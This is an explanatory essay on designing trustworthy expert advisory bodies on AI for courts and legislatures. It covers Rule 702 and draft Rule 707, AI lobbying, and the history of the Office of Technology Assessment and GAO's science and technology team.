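# Designing expert advisory bodies on AI that judges and legislators can trust

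## What do judges and legislators need from expert advisers on AI?

An expert advisory body is a standing or temporary group that gives technical advice to decision-makers but does not make the decision itself. Governments, legislatures and courts have relied on such bodies for decades, on subjects from climate change to forensic science. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a difficult subject for them because much of the best knowledge about AI models is held by the companies that build and sell them, known as developers. Those with the most capable models are known as frontier developers. Anyone who wants help with a technical question about AI therefore has to worry about whether the adviser knows enough and whether the adviser stands to gain from the answer.

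Suppose a federal judge in the United States is hearing a lawsuit over a chatbot. The plaintiff wants to call a computer scientist who ran several thousand test conversations and concluded that the chatbot's safety filter was defective. The developer's lawyers want to keep that testimony from the jury. Meanwhile, a congressional aide must draft a bill on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Neither the judge nor the aide has a background in machine learning, but each can check part of what people tell them.

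### What the judge can check

Federal judges decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which shaped the rule, the Supreme Court made trial judges gatekeepers who must exclude unreliable scientific testimony. Six years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, it extended that duty to all expert testimony. Under the current wording in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on enough facts or data, reliable methods produced it, and the opinion reflects a reliable use of those methods on the facts of the case.

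Under *Daubert*, judges can also consider whether an expert's technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The Court called this list neither complete nor decisive.

The judge can answer some of these questions from the file. Publications are easy to look up, and so is whether the computer scientist devised the method in ordinary research or for this lawsuit, a factor that an appeals court added later. A careful lawyer can often spot a conclusion that goes well beyond the data. The error rate is harder to assess because the figure in the expert's report is probably the chatbot's failure rate, whereas *Daubert* concerns how often the expert's *test* gives a wrong answer. Telling the two apart already takes some understanding of how such testing works. A judge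 alone cannot establish whether several thousand scripted conversations resemble the plaintiff's own, or whether the developer has altered the model since.

The standard for admitting expert testimony is also lower than it sounds. The drafters' notes to the rule describe exclusion as the exception and require testimony to be reliable, which is easier to show than that it is correct. Two experts with opposite conclusions can both meet the standard, and the jury then chooses between them. But the drafters amended the rule in 2023 because many courts had left jurors to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly. In the drafters' view, the judge must settle these questions first, though they are the ones judges are least comfortable answering.

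In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the drafting committee's reporter recalls a conversation with the scientist Eric Lander, who was then working on a review of forensic testimony for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as a pretext for adding a long note on what makes forensic evidence reliable. The reporter told him that notes exist to explain real changes to the text. When the committee later made a real change, it used the note to tell judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible.

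For AI, the equivalent guidance is still a draft. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes as chair of that committee that an AI program's unreliability may be "buried in the program", where nobody can cross-examine it. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI. It does not clearly cover AI output that arrives with no expert at all, such as a facial recognition match from a witness who merely "pressed the button". The committee's draft Rule 707 would close that gap, and the note to the draft tells the judge what to look into:

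- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output;
- whether evaluators (organisations that test AI models) independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the opposing side can get access too.

These are good questions, but a judge could ask them all and still be unable to weigh the answers. The committee ran into the same difficulty. In May 2026 it held the draft back so that technology experts could examine it first, and it scheduled a symposium for October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from a group of corporate defence lawyers, proposed an agenda for the event. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's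 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Those who responded may be more enthusiastic about AI than other judges. In any case, using a chatbot to summarise a brief does not equip anyone to assess whether a test of that chatbot was sound.

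### What the aide can check

A legislative aide has more freedom than a judge but less structure, because no rule tells legislators what counts as reliable expert advice. The aide can read what other states have passed. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Illinois legislators have since passed a bill that adds yearly third-party audits. An aide can easily copy the audit clause, but needs help from someone who has tested for dangerous capabilities to judge whether an auditor could find one in the time allowed, or whether a developer who calls the clause unworkable is right.

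Many people are in the aide's position. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. For 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* gives 1,346 bills across 48 states. A later tally in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, gives more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. The later tally has more bills but fewer states, which suggests that the two sources define an AI bill differently, so the trend deserves more confidence than any single figure. Far fewer bills have become law. Babwah Brennen found 109 enacted in 29 states by 1 July 2026, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date a year earlier. Few of them concern frontier models, and legislatures spent much more of the year on chatbots, children and consumer protection.

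AI companies' lobbying has grown faster than lawmaking. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6m on it, Meta spent $26m and Google spent $16.5m, according to Transformer. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22m and Anthropic $3.53m, according to Golem (2026), nearly as much as the two spent in all of 2025. Quartz (2026) reports that their joint spending was 23% higher in the second quarter than in the first. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, and met White House officials and lawmakers in both chambers. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group, which found that 11 technology companies spent $20m in the first three months of the year, including $7.1m by Meta.

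In these totals, the figures for companies such as Meta and Google overstate their lobbying on AI because they include lobbying on matters that have little to do with it. The disclosures are also federal, so they leave out lobbying in the statehouses, where most of the bills are. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* measures AI lobbying more directly by counting what Washington lobbying firms earned from AI-related work, which reached a record of almost $130m in 2025.

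Company briefings carry so much weight partly because of money, but also because congressional staff need usable explanations quickly and developers can supply them, with engineers to answer follow-up questions. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff come to him with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Congress has few technical experts of its own, and it cannot match the salaries and stock that developers offer. It also drafts its own laws, whereas in parliamentary systems civil servants do more of the policy work. In the 1990s, it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical studies for its committees.

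A company briefing may be accurate but leave out important facts, and an aide cannot detect those omissions by checking each statement. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants a broker who can help legislators "understand what they're not being told".

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

The most widely used account of what makes expert advice useful comes from research on environmental policy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that technical information influences decisions only when its users see it as credible, legitimate and relevant. Users find advice credible when they believe it is technically sound, and legitimate when they believe its producers worked fairly and considered the concerns of the user's side. Relevance, which the paper calls "salience", means that the advice bears on the choice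 at hand and arrives in time to affect it. A 2003 paper by the same group, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, condenses the argument.

All three are judgments by users, and different users judge differently. State officials may see their geological survey as authoritative because they know it employs the best geologists around, while a landowner may see it as ignorant because he thinks it has never understood the local ground.

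A body can easily have one quality and lack another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific undertaking, but its main audience, the governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began with elaborate arrangements for credibility, including peer review and careful vetting of participants. Even so, participants from developing countries began to question a process that included so few of their scientists. Similarly, a developer's briefing to the aide is timely, relevant and possibly correct, but the developer's critics had no part in it.

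Credibility is especially hard for the judge and the aide to assess, since by assumption they cannot test the substance of the advice. Cash and colleagues observed that people in this position judge "by proxy". They look at how the work was done, who took part and which organisation stands behind it, and they discount findings that they think "interests" have shaped. They are also more likely to trust what others already trust. An adviser's reputation can therefore be better or worse than its accuracy warrants, and opponents of a finding exploit this by playing up any uncertainty or disagreement among experts to damage its credibility.

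Improving one quality of expert advice can weaken another. If legislators help choose the questions, the answers become more useful, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Experts who work in isolation look more independent but risk answering questions nobody asked.

### Independent of whom?

Calling an adviser "independent" means little without saying from whom. Independence from industry is the obvious concern with AI. A developer can influence an adviser through pay, research grants or the prospect of a job, and also through access, since an evaluator often needs the developer's permission to test a model. Independence from government depends on who appoints the members, controls the budget, may edit the text and can close the body down. Advisers also need independence from groups that campaign for a particular outcome, on any side, and from those groups' donors.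 These groups are entitled to submit comments, as many did on draft Rule 707, but they threaten an adviser's independence when they choose the experts or pay for the conclusions.

Protecting an advisory body from one source of pressure does not protect it from others. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can attract top talent. The exemption helps it compete with developers for staff but does not protect it from pressure from ministers.

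A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or similar stake that could affect an adviser's judgment, which is narrower than a lack of neutrality. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has many chip experts but earns its revenue from the chip sales that export rules would restrict. An Nvidia engineer who opposes those rules has a conflict of interest. A professor who has no holdings in the industry but has argued in print for ten years that the rules are a mistake has an opinion, not a conflict of interest. It helps to ask what an adviser would lose by reaching the opposite conclusion. The engineer could lose money or a job.

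Opinions and stakes sometimes overlap, since a professor whose career rests on one testing method has a professional stake in its reputation. The distinction still matters for staffing a panel. Anyone who knows the field well will hold views about it, so excluding everyone with an opinion would leave only people who had not thought about the subject. A panel should balance its members' opinions, mostly for the sake of legitimacy, and handle their stakes through disclosure (declaring the interest), recusal (stepping aside from a particular task) or a waiver (formal permission to serve despite the interest).

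### How to tell whether a body worked

Three kinds of body might give the judge and the aide what they need. Offices such as the Office of Technology Assessment serve legislatures by studying a technology's likely effects and the policy options it raises. International panels serve many governments at once. The IPCC is the best known, and the United Nations and the European Union now have panels on AI. Courts draw on their own experts, who may be an individual the judge appoints under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a technical committee that helps supervise a company after a judgment, or the scientists who write a reference manual for judges.

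Reputation is a poor guide to which of these succeeded, for the reasons Cash and colleagues gave. The historical record allows three stricter tests. The first is whether opposing sides used the advice. If both the sponsors and the opponents of a bill cite the same study, it probably had some legitimacy with each, although a study vague enough to please everyone would also pass. The second is whether the findings held up. That takes years to learn, and in AI a statement can go out of date without having been wrong, so the fair comparison is with the evidence available when the experts wrote. The third is whether the body survived publishing a finding that angered a government, an industry or a powerful campaign. A body that has never published such a finding has not faced this test, however long it has existed.

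There are few advisory bodies to study, and countries did not adopt them at random. These cases cannot show how much a given rule on funding or membership improves the odds of success, because the effects of a body's design are hard to separate from those of the politics of its time. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment amid a drive for smaller government, so the closure by itself does not prove that the office's safeguards failed or that its findings gave offence. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. One government-funded body that published findings its government did not want to hear is enough to show that public funding does not always silence advisers. Documents from the time can also show the order of events, and sometimes the motives.

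Comparing similar cases helps somewhat. Cash and colleagues compared water management in Nebraska, where local officials acted as go-betweens for farmers and scientists, with parts of Texas without such go-betweens, and found usable models of the region's aquifer only in Nebraska. Even so, they wrote that they had "yet to identify a successful formula" for balancing the three qualities. Later work adds less support than it might seem to. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a qualitative study with no control group, took its criteria from the same framework, so it was unlikely to find that a fourth quality mattered more.

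## How did the Office of Technology Assessment work, and why was it closed?

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that it would no longer have to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. Executive agencies proposed many of the new technology programmes and also supplied the experts who testified about them. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees were taking advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend its money. In the 1972 debate Representative Charles Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by agency experts. Both speeches appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history written for Congress by one of its support agencies. These legislators wanted independence from the White House and said much less about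 industry.

### The board, the director and the council

The Technology Assessment Act required OTA to give Congress "early indications" of the good and bad effects a technology was likely to have. A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives governed the office. Each group had three members from the majority party and three from the minority. The director was a thirteenth member without a vote, and the chair alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress. Republicans always had half the votes on the board, even though Democrats controlled the House for all but the last months of OTA's existence.

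The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. The director hired the staff. Neither the director nor the deputy could hold another job, or any position in an organisation that did business with OTA.

That ban did not cover the Technology Assessment Advisory Council, which reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. The council had ten members from outside government, chosen by the board, plus the heads of two other congressional agencies, the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service. OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) lists nine outside members. Five were or had been senior executives, at Dow Chemical, IBM, General Motors, a food company and a coal mine, and most of the others had made their careers in universities. Their influence was probably modest. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill to create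 OTA, told a hearing in 1977 that Congress had invented the council in a hurry and never properly defined its role.

### From request to release

Four congressional committees requested OTA's 1995 study of a super-efficient family car. Committee requests had to come from the chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. In practice, the chair and the senior minority member usually asked together. OTA's board and director could also start a study, but ordinary members of Congress could not request one.

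OTA's staff then checked whether they had the resources for a study, whether they could provide useful information, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan, according to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*. The director sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to proceed.

For each major study, the staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with an interest in the outcome, including industry members, academics, campaigners and state officials. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The staff deliberately looked for members who would disagree and did not ask them to reach consensus. This helped keep OTA independent from industry, because a company's representative could object to a draft but could not bargain over the wording by withholding agreement, as a member of a consensus committee can. The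 staff could listen and still write what they thought the evidence supported.

OTA's staff did most of the research and drafting. The office employed about 200 people. Two-thirds were researchers, and more than half of the researchers had doctorates. About 40% of the research staff were temporary, hired for particular studies. Contractors analysed data and wrote case studies. When a draft was ready, OTA staff and outside experts reviewed it, the director approved it, and the board read it and authorised its release. The report went to the committees that had asked for it, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could then read the full report. OTA kept full responsibility for the content and conclusions, so nobody could present a report as the view of the panel or of the companies represented on it.

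The board could therefore refuse a study and, in principle, hold back a finished one. Because the parties had equal numbers of seats, neither could approve a study without at least one vote from the other.

### Why the reports offered options

OTA reports explained a technology, estimated its effects and set out several options for Congress, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, but did not recommend one. By contrast, the National Academies, private bodies that also advise Congress, generally convene experts who agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 2006 that many legislators want a trustworthy account of the choices and prefer to make up their own minds. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, argue that elected officials should choose because the choice usually involves a trade-off between values.

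Offering options did not make OTA's reports entirely neutral. Choosing which options to include and which effects to measure required value judgements, and Richard Sclove, in a 2010 report for the Wilson Center, criticised OTA for obscuring them. A factual finding can also nearly settle a policy question. For example, OTA concluded that cholesterol screening for elderly people would be prohibitively expensive, which left supporters of screening with few options. OTA's managers knew it was hard to inform policy without prescribing it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1994) mentions an internal rethink of how "prescriptive or conclusive" its reports should be.

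### The missile defence dispute

OTA's most contested work concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, who decades later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a background paper for OTA on space-based weapons that would destroy missiles with beams of energy. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later summed up OTA's position as a technical judgement that missile defence would not work as claimed.

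The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the paper in 1984. It accused part of OTA of putting the political goal of discrediting the initiative ahead of balanced analysis, and said the paper disclosed highly sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme's office and from Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review it. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to strategic defence.

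Neither the paper's critics nor its reviewers were ideal. The programme office had a conflict of interest, since its budget depended on the idea being workable. Gibbons's three reviewers, if Heritage described them fairly, had no such conflict but shared an opinion, so their review could not persuade the paper's opponents that OTA had heard their side, even if the physics was right. The review could support the paper's credibility but do little for its legitimacy.

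Heritage also found a possible gap in the safeguards, and was especially worried about products that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Accounts differ on how much the board reviewed. According to the 1996 annual report, it reviewed all reports before release, but according to Princeton University, it reviewed all *major* studies, which might not include a background paper. The Heritage paper nevertheless praised OTA's quality controls, calling them about as careful as those of its sister agencies, and agreed that Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbies and the executive branch.

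The resentment lasted, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". OTA nonetheless kept working for more than a decade after the 1984 dispute over a finding that angered the president, and its budget grew for most of that time. It also had admirers among supporters of missile defence. In 1995 Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, said his panel had just added $800 million to missile defence accounts and had drawn many of its arguments from OTA studies of missile proliferation and related subjects.

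### What it cost and produced

OTA began in the 1974 budget year with $2 million and 42 staff. By 1995 its budget was almost $22 million, though it had peaked three years earlier after adjusting for inflation. Staff numbers are harder to compare over time because the definition changed. Between 1978 and 1991 the reported total stayed between 123 and 143, in line with a ceiling Congress wrote into its spending laws. It then jumped, reaching 210 in 1993, perhaps because OTA had started to count contractors. In March 1995 the office had 190 employees, according to *On the Edge* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics.

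Over its life, OTA published 755 reports, counting full assessments, background papers and shorter documents. It released 50 in 1993 and a record 61 in its last year. Its budget was less than 1% of what Congress spent on the legislative branch, and about a twentieth of the General Accounting Office's.

Supporters argued that OTA paid for itself. In a speech opposing the office's closure, Representative James Walsh, a Republican, said its study of a Social Security Administration plan to buy computers had saved the government $368 million, about 17 times OTA's annual budget. That figure presumably assumes the purchase would otherwise have gone ahead as planned.

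### Neutrality as a way to survive

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, a 1996 study by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, argues that whether experts who work for politicians take sides depends on how their institution is built. A president's advisers answer to one person, who can reward loyalty, whereas OTA answered to dozens of committee leaders in two chambers and to a board split evenly between the parties. Any of them could make trouble for it, and the minority of one year might control its budget the next. On this account, taking sides would have won OTA some friends but also made it enemies with power over its money, so its safest course was to stay neutral and be useful to everybody, whatever the personal views of its staff.

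Gibbons's predecessor as OTA director lasted less than a year because Congress disliked the direction he was taking, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of concentrating on subjects that interested Senator Edward Kennedy and of always agreeing with him. Gibbons then ran the office for 13 years and kept it out of controversy where he could. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, think tanks of the right and the centre-left, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because of its "efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

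In the missile defence paper, OTA stayed neutral on whether Congress should fund the programme but published a judgement on whether the weapons could work. The office stood by that judgement. An office concerned only with its own survival would probably have avoided the subject.

### What happened in 1995

Republicans won the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years, on a platform that included cutting committee staff by a third. According to Graves and Schuman, Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to close one of Congress's own agencies to give Republicans the moral authority to cut the executive branch more deeply. In December, Senate Republicans voted to recommend closing OTA. Connie Mack, who had helped write the plan, became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that set OTA's budget.

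Party leaders handled the question of closing OTA through the budget process and kept it from the two committees that oversaw the office's statute. The House never formally appointed its half of the board that year, although the representatives involved acted as members anyway. Every board member, Republican or Democrat, publicly supported the office.

In June the House voted 228 to 201 for a plan by Amo Houghton, a Republican who was in line to chair OTA's board, to keep OTA alive on $15 million inside the Congressional Research Service. A second vote, needed to put the plan into the spending bill, failed by 213 to 214. The plan's supporters said the presiding officer had ended the vote while two of them were hurrying in. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to repeat the vote the next day, and the plan passed by 220 to 204, as AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995)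 reported. The Congressional Research Service history states that the plan did not pass, but it overlooks this last vote.

The Senate, however, rejected a similar rescue on 20 July by 54 votes to 45. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported that all but one of the Republicans due to negotiate the final bill seemed to oppose keeping the office. In those negotiations, an amendment to fund OTA failed on a tied vote. The office closed at the end of September. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October because he thought Congress should not settle its own budget before the public's, but he signed an identical one in November.

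Congress set aside $3,615,000 for what the *Congressional Record* calls "an orderly shutdown" of OTA. The money covered 60 days' severance pay and a team of 17 that distributed the last reports and put the full collection on CD-ROM.

Several Republicans defended OTA, so its closure is hard to explain simply as one party losing trust in it. They included Houghton, Weldon and Henry Hyde in the House, and Orrin Hatch, Ted Stevens and Charles Grassley in the Senate. Ron Packard, who led the effort to close OTA in the House, admitted that it had "done a good job". A Heritage Foundation witness told the budget committees that it did "good work and useful work" but should still be closed. The need to save money does not explain much either. According to Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, more than enough to cover the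 $15 million.

Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, concluded that Congress chose to close OTA because its budget was tiny, few voters had heard of it and no constituency depended on it. He saw the closure as a symbolic cut by a legislature that wanted to look frugal but could not touch programmes with powerful defenders. A *New York Times* report from the time, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), supports his point about visibility, describing the office as widely praised but little known to the public.

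Bimber's two arguments are consistent. Neutrality won OTA defenders in both parties and protected it from legislators who might have punished it for taking sides. It could not protect OTA from leaders who wanted something small to abolish, because they could close the office without disliking its work. Congress would have found it harder to do without OTA's closest sister agencies. It needs the Congressional Budget Office's figures to write a budget, and its members constantly send questions to the Congressional Research Service. Bimber noted that OTA had no comparably fixed place in lawmaking, so Congress could pass its bills the following year without it.

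House leaders allowed only amendments that added nothing to the bill's total, so Houghton had to fund OTA with money from another agency. He took it from the Library of Congress, and the Librarian then urged members to vote against his amendment.

### The criticisms

Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with former OTA assistant director Peter Blair, reports that critics called the office partisan, unfocused and often too slow. Packard and others added that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Some critics had better evidence than others.

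The complaint about speed had the most support, including from people who liked the office. Studies took about 18 months on average, and a Congress lasts two years, so a committee that waited six months to ask could easily receive its answer after the next election. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, wrote in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after the decisions they concerned. OTA's defenders replied that it also gave briefings and wrote short memoranda, and that at its busiest it testified to committees more than once a week. Some reports stayed useful for years, such as the 1975 study of tanker safety that OTA reissued in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

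OTA's first critics had nearly the opposite complaint, that it produced too many short analyses, while later ones accused it of concentrating on long-range work. Gregory Kunkle's essay in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* argues that the way OTA answered its first critics limited what it could say when similar charges came back in 1995. Careful, heavily reviewed studies answered the charge of shoddiness well but did less to answer the charge of slowness. Slowness would be a worse problem for a body advising on AI, because several generations of models can come and go in 18 months.

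Packard's argument about duplication was weaker. He told the House that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which both had science staff, could do the same work. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed, although it voted to close OTA. It reported that OTA and the Congressional Research Service differed so much in purpose, methods and governance that merging them would substantially harm the Research Service. The House committee also named the National Academy of Sciences as a substitute, but the Academy wrote to Congress in support of keeping OTA. Congress could get reports on most of OTA's subjects elsewhere, but few of those sources had a board with equal numbers from each party or aimed to set out options for legislators.

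Suspicion of bias is harder to assess, because most of the evidence consists of examples, most often missile defence. In a 2019 hearing printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020), the senior Republican, Frank Lucas, recalled that many in his party had believed OTA was no longer unbiased. A 2004 article in the journal *The New Atlantis* called this belief the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing OTA back. Neither statement shows that the belief decided the 1995 votes. Graves and Schuman rank it, along with anger over missile defence, far below the wish for a symbolic cut.

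The critics had a point about OTA's structure. Committee chairs requested the studies, and Democrats chaired the House committees for 20 years. Even if each study was fair, the work as a whole could favor the party that chose most of the questions. The evenly split board and the habit of joint requests reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In 1993, Gibbons and several senior colleagues left for the Clinton White House, which Republicans who already had doubts could easily have seen as confirmation.

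The charge that OTA served a narrow constituency best fits how it was closed. The statute gave ordinary members no way to request a study, and only 31 legislators ever served on the board. OTA worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year and sent its summaries to everyone, so its audience was wider than the critics implied. But reading a summary gives a legislator little reason to fight for the office that wrote it. The people who fought hardest for OTA in 1995 had mostly sat on the board or run committees that used its work, and they were slightly too few to save it.

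Company executives sat on OTA's council and panels, yet none of the main criticisms accused it of serving companies. This is some evidence that OTA's way of using industry experts, which was to consult widely but let only its staff control the text, worked. It isn't proof, because OTA's opponents in 1995 were mostly conservatives who had little reason to look for corporate influence.

Congress ended OTA's funding without repealing the law that created it. *Office of Technology Assessment*, in the U.S. Code, still contains the provision creating the office and the rules for its board, director and council. Legislators trying to revive the office have therefore needed little more than money and a new board, but so far they have not secured the money.

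## What have Congress and other parliaments used instead?

After 1995, much of OTA's work passed to the General Accounting Office, an existing agency that audits federal programmes for Congress. It began producing technology assessments in 2002, was renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, and has about 3,000 staff. European parliaments kept their own small technology assessment offices, several of them modelled on OTA.

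### GAO's science team

In a spending bill for the 2019 budget year, Congress asked GAO to create a "new more prominent office" for science and technology, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 with 49 people. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) described a plan to reach 70 that year and perhaps 140 later. The team had 116 staff in 2021 (GAO, 2022), and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, more than the plan had envisaged. OTA was about that size in 1995, when counts of its staff ranged from about 150 to 190.

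Comparing headcounts overstates the team's capacity for technology assessment, because the team also audits federal science programmes. Between 2019 and early 2025 it issued 67 audit reports and 32 technology assessments, six of them in 2024.

Any committee or member of Congress may ask GAO for work, but under its rules, studies required by law and requests from committee leaders come before requests from individual members. GAO says it had responded to every congressional request on science and technology up to February 2025. It also starts many assessments itself, so that one report can serve several committees. Its 2023 study of fusion energy was for four committees and eight individual members. GAO also assigned senior officials as "ambassadors" to legislators without a leadership post, a group OTA had trouble reaching. The ambassadors contacted more than 150 of these legislators in 2024.

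Unlike OTA, which had an evenly split board, the team has no group of legislators to approve its subjects or release its reports, so its legitimacy depends on GAO's general reputation for fairness.

### An auditor's method

An audit compares what an agency did with what the law or good practice required, and usually ends in recommendations. Agencies agreed with 194 of the 210 recommendations from the science team's audits and had carried out 94 by early 2025. A technology assessment has no such standard to apply, because nobody has set out what a new technology ought to do, so GAO offers policy options instead, much as OTA did. GAO's assessment of AI for forecasting storms, floods and wildfires offered five, including ways to close gaps in the data that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas.

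GAO's auditing habits show mainly in how it checks its assessments. Staff verify each one internally, then send it to the relevant federal agencies and to outside experts from industry, universities, government and non-profit groups. As at OTA, reviewers can object, but staff control the text.

Critics thought this culture would produce careful reports about the past. In 2019 two Democratic representatives, Mark Takano and Sean Casten, wrote that the Congressional Research Service "summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates". The House Appropriations Committee agreed that GAO's structure and culture somewhat limited its ability to replace OTA. GAO has since done better than they feared, at least in its choice of subjects. The team published its first assessment of AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and seven more by early 2025.

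Limited access to information is probably a more serious problem for GAO than culture. Much of the credibility of its audits comes from its legal right to see federal agencies' records, but it generally has no right to see private developers' records. It can examine how a department uses AI, but for frontier models it depends on what companies publish or volunteer. When GAO assessed the environmental effects of generative AI in April 2025, it found that companies were generally not reporting the details of their energy and water use.

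### The 2019 study and the bids to revive OTA

While GAO was hiring, the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit chartered by Congress, studied what else legislators needed. Thomas (2019) reports in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that NAPA interviewed 127 people, only 24 of them current congressional staff. Some staff said they were too busy to talk. The one sitting member who took part, the physicist Bill Foster, already wanted OTA back. The study is therefore better evidence of what people around Congress thought than of what most legislators would have used.

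Participants wanted answers within hours or days, personal advice from experts, introductions to leading scientists, and detailed reports. Of these, OTA had been best at detailed reports.

NAPA weighed three options. Congress could strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service, create a new agency, or strengthen both and add a small advisory office. NAPA chose the third. It thought a revived OTA would give strong advice but would be hard to establish and open to the same "political challenges" that had closed the first one. An eminent scientist would lead the advisory office, help committees hire their own advisers and commission work on emerging issues.

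Takano's deputy chief of staff, Yuri Beckelman, objected that Congress, not NAPA, should decide what Congress could defend. He also thought a lone adviser would be much harder to defend than an office with a bipartisan board and a body of users. The 1995 votes only partly support him, because OTA's board and users defended the office but failed to save it.

The study's timing hurt the revival campaign. The House had passed a bill with $6 million to restart OTA, but Senate appropriators allocated nothing while they waited for NAPA's study, and the money never came. A separate bill, which ExecutiveGov described as bipartisan, would have made OTA more transparent and required it to avoid duplicating GAO's work. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022 (Falls Church News-Press, *Beyer Reintroduces Tech Improvement Act*, 2022). In May 2025 Takano and other House members asked for $6 million again,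 in a letter quoted in the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. All 34 signatories were Democrats. Late that year, Takano's office told Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) that it looked forward to reintroducing the bill "later this Congress", which ends in January 2027.

Graves and Schuman, writing soon after the NAPA study, favoured both a stronger GAO team and a new OTA. The newest proposals build on what exists. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would write GAO's science team into law for ten years, let any committee or member request its help, give its staff "complete research independence" and list its budget separately. It would authorise $13.4 million a year, or about $77,000 for each of 175 staff, so GAO would have to add its own money to keep the team at its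 present size. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an adviser's office close to the one NAPA proposed. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for sponsors for both bills.

### GAO's quarrel with the White House

GAO also judges whether a president has unlawfully withheld money that Congress voted to spend. It has repeatedly found that the Trump administration did so, and GAO's own budget has become part of the dispute.

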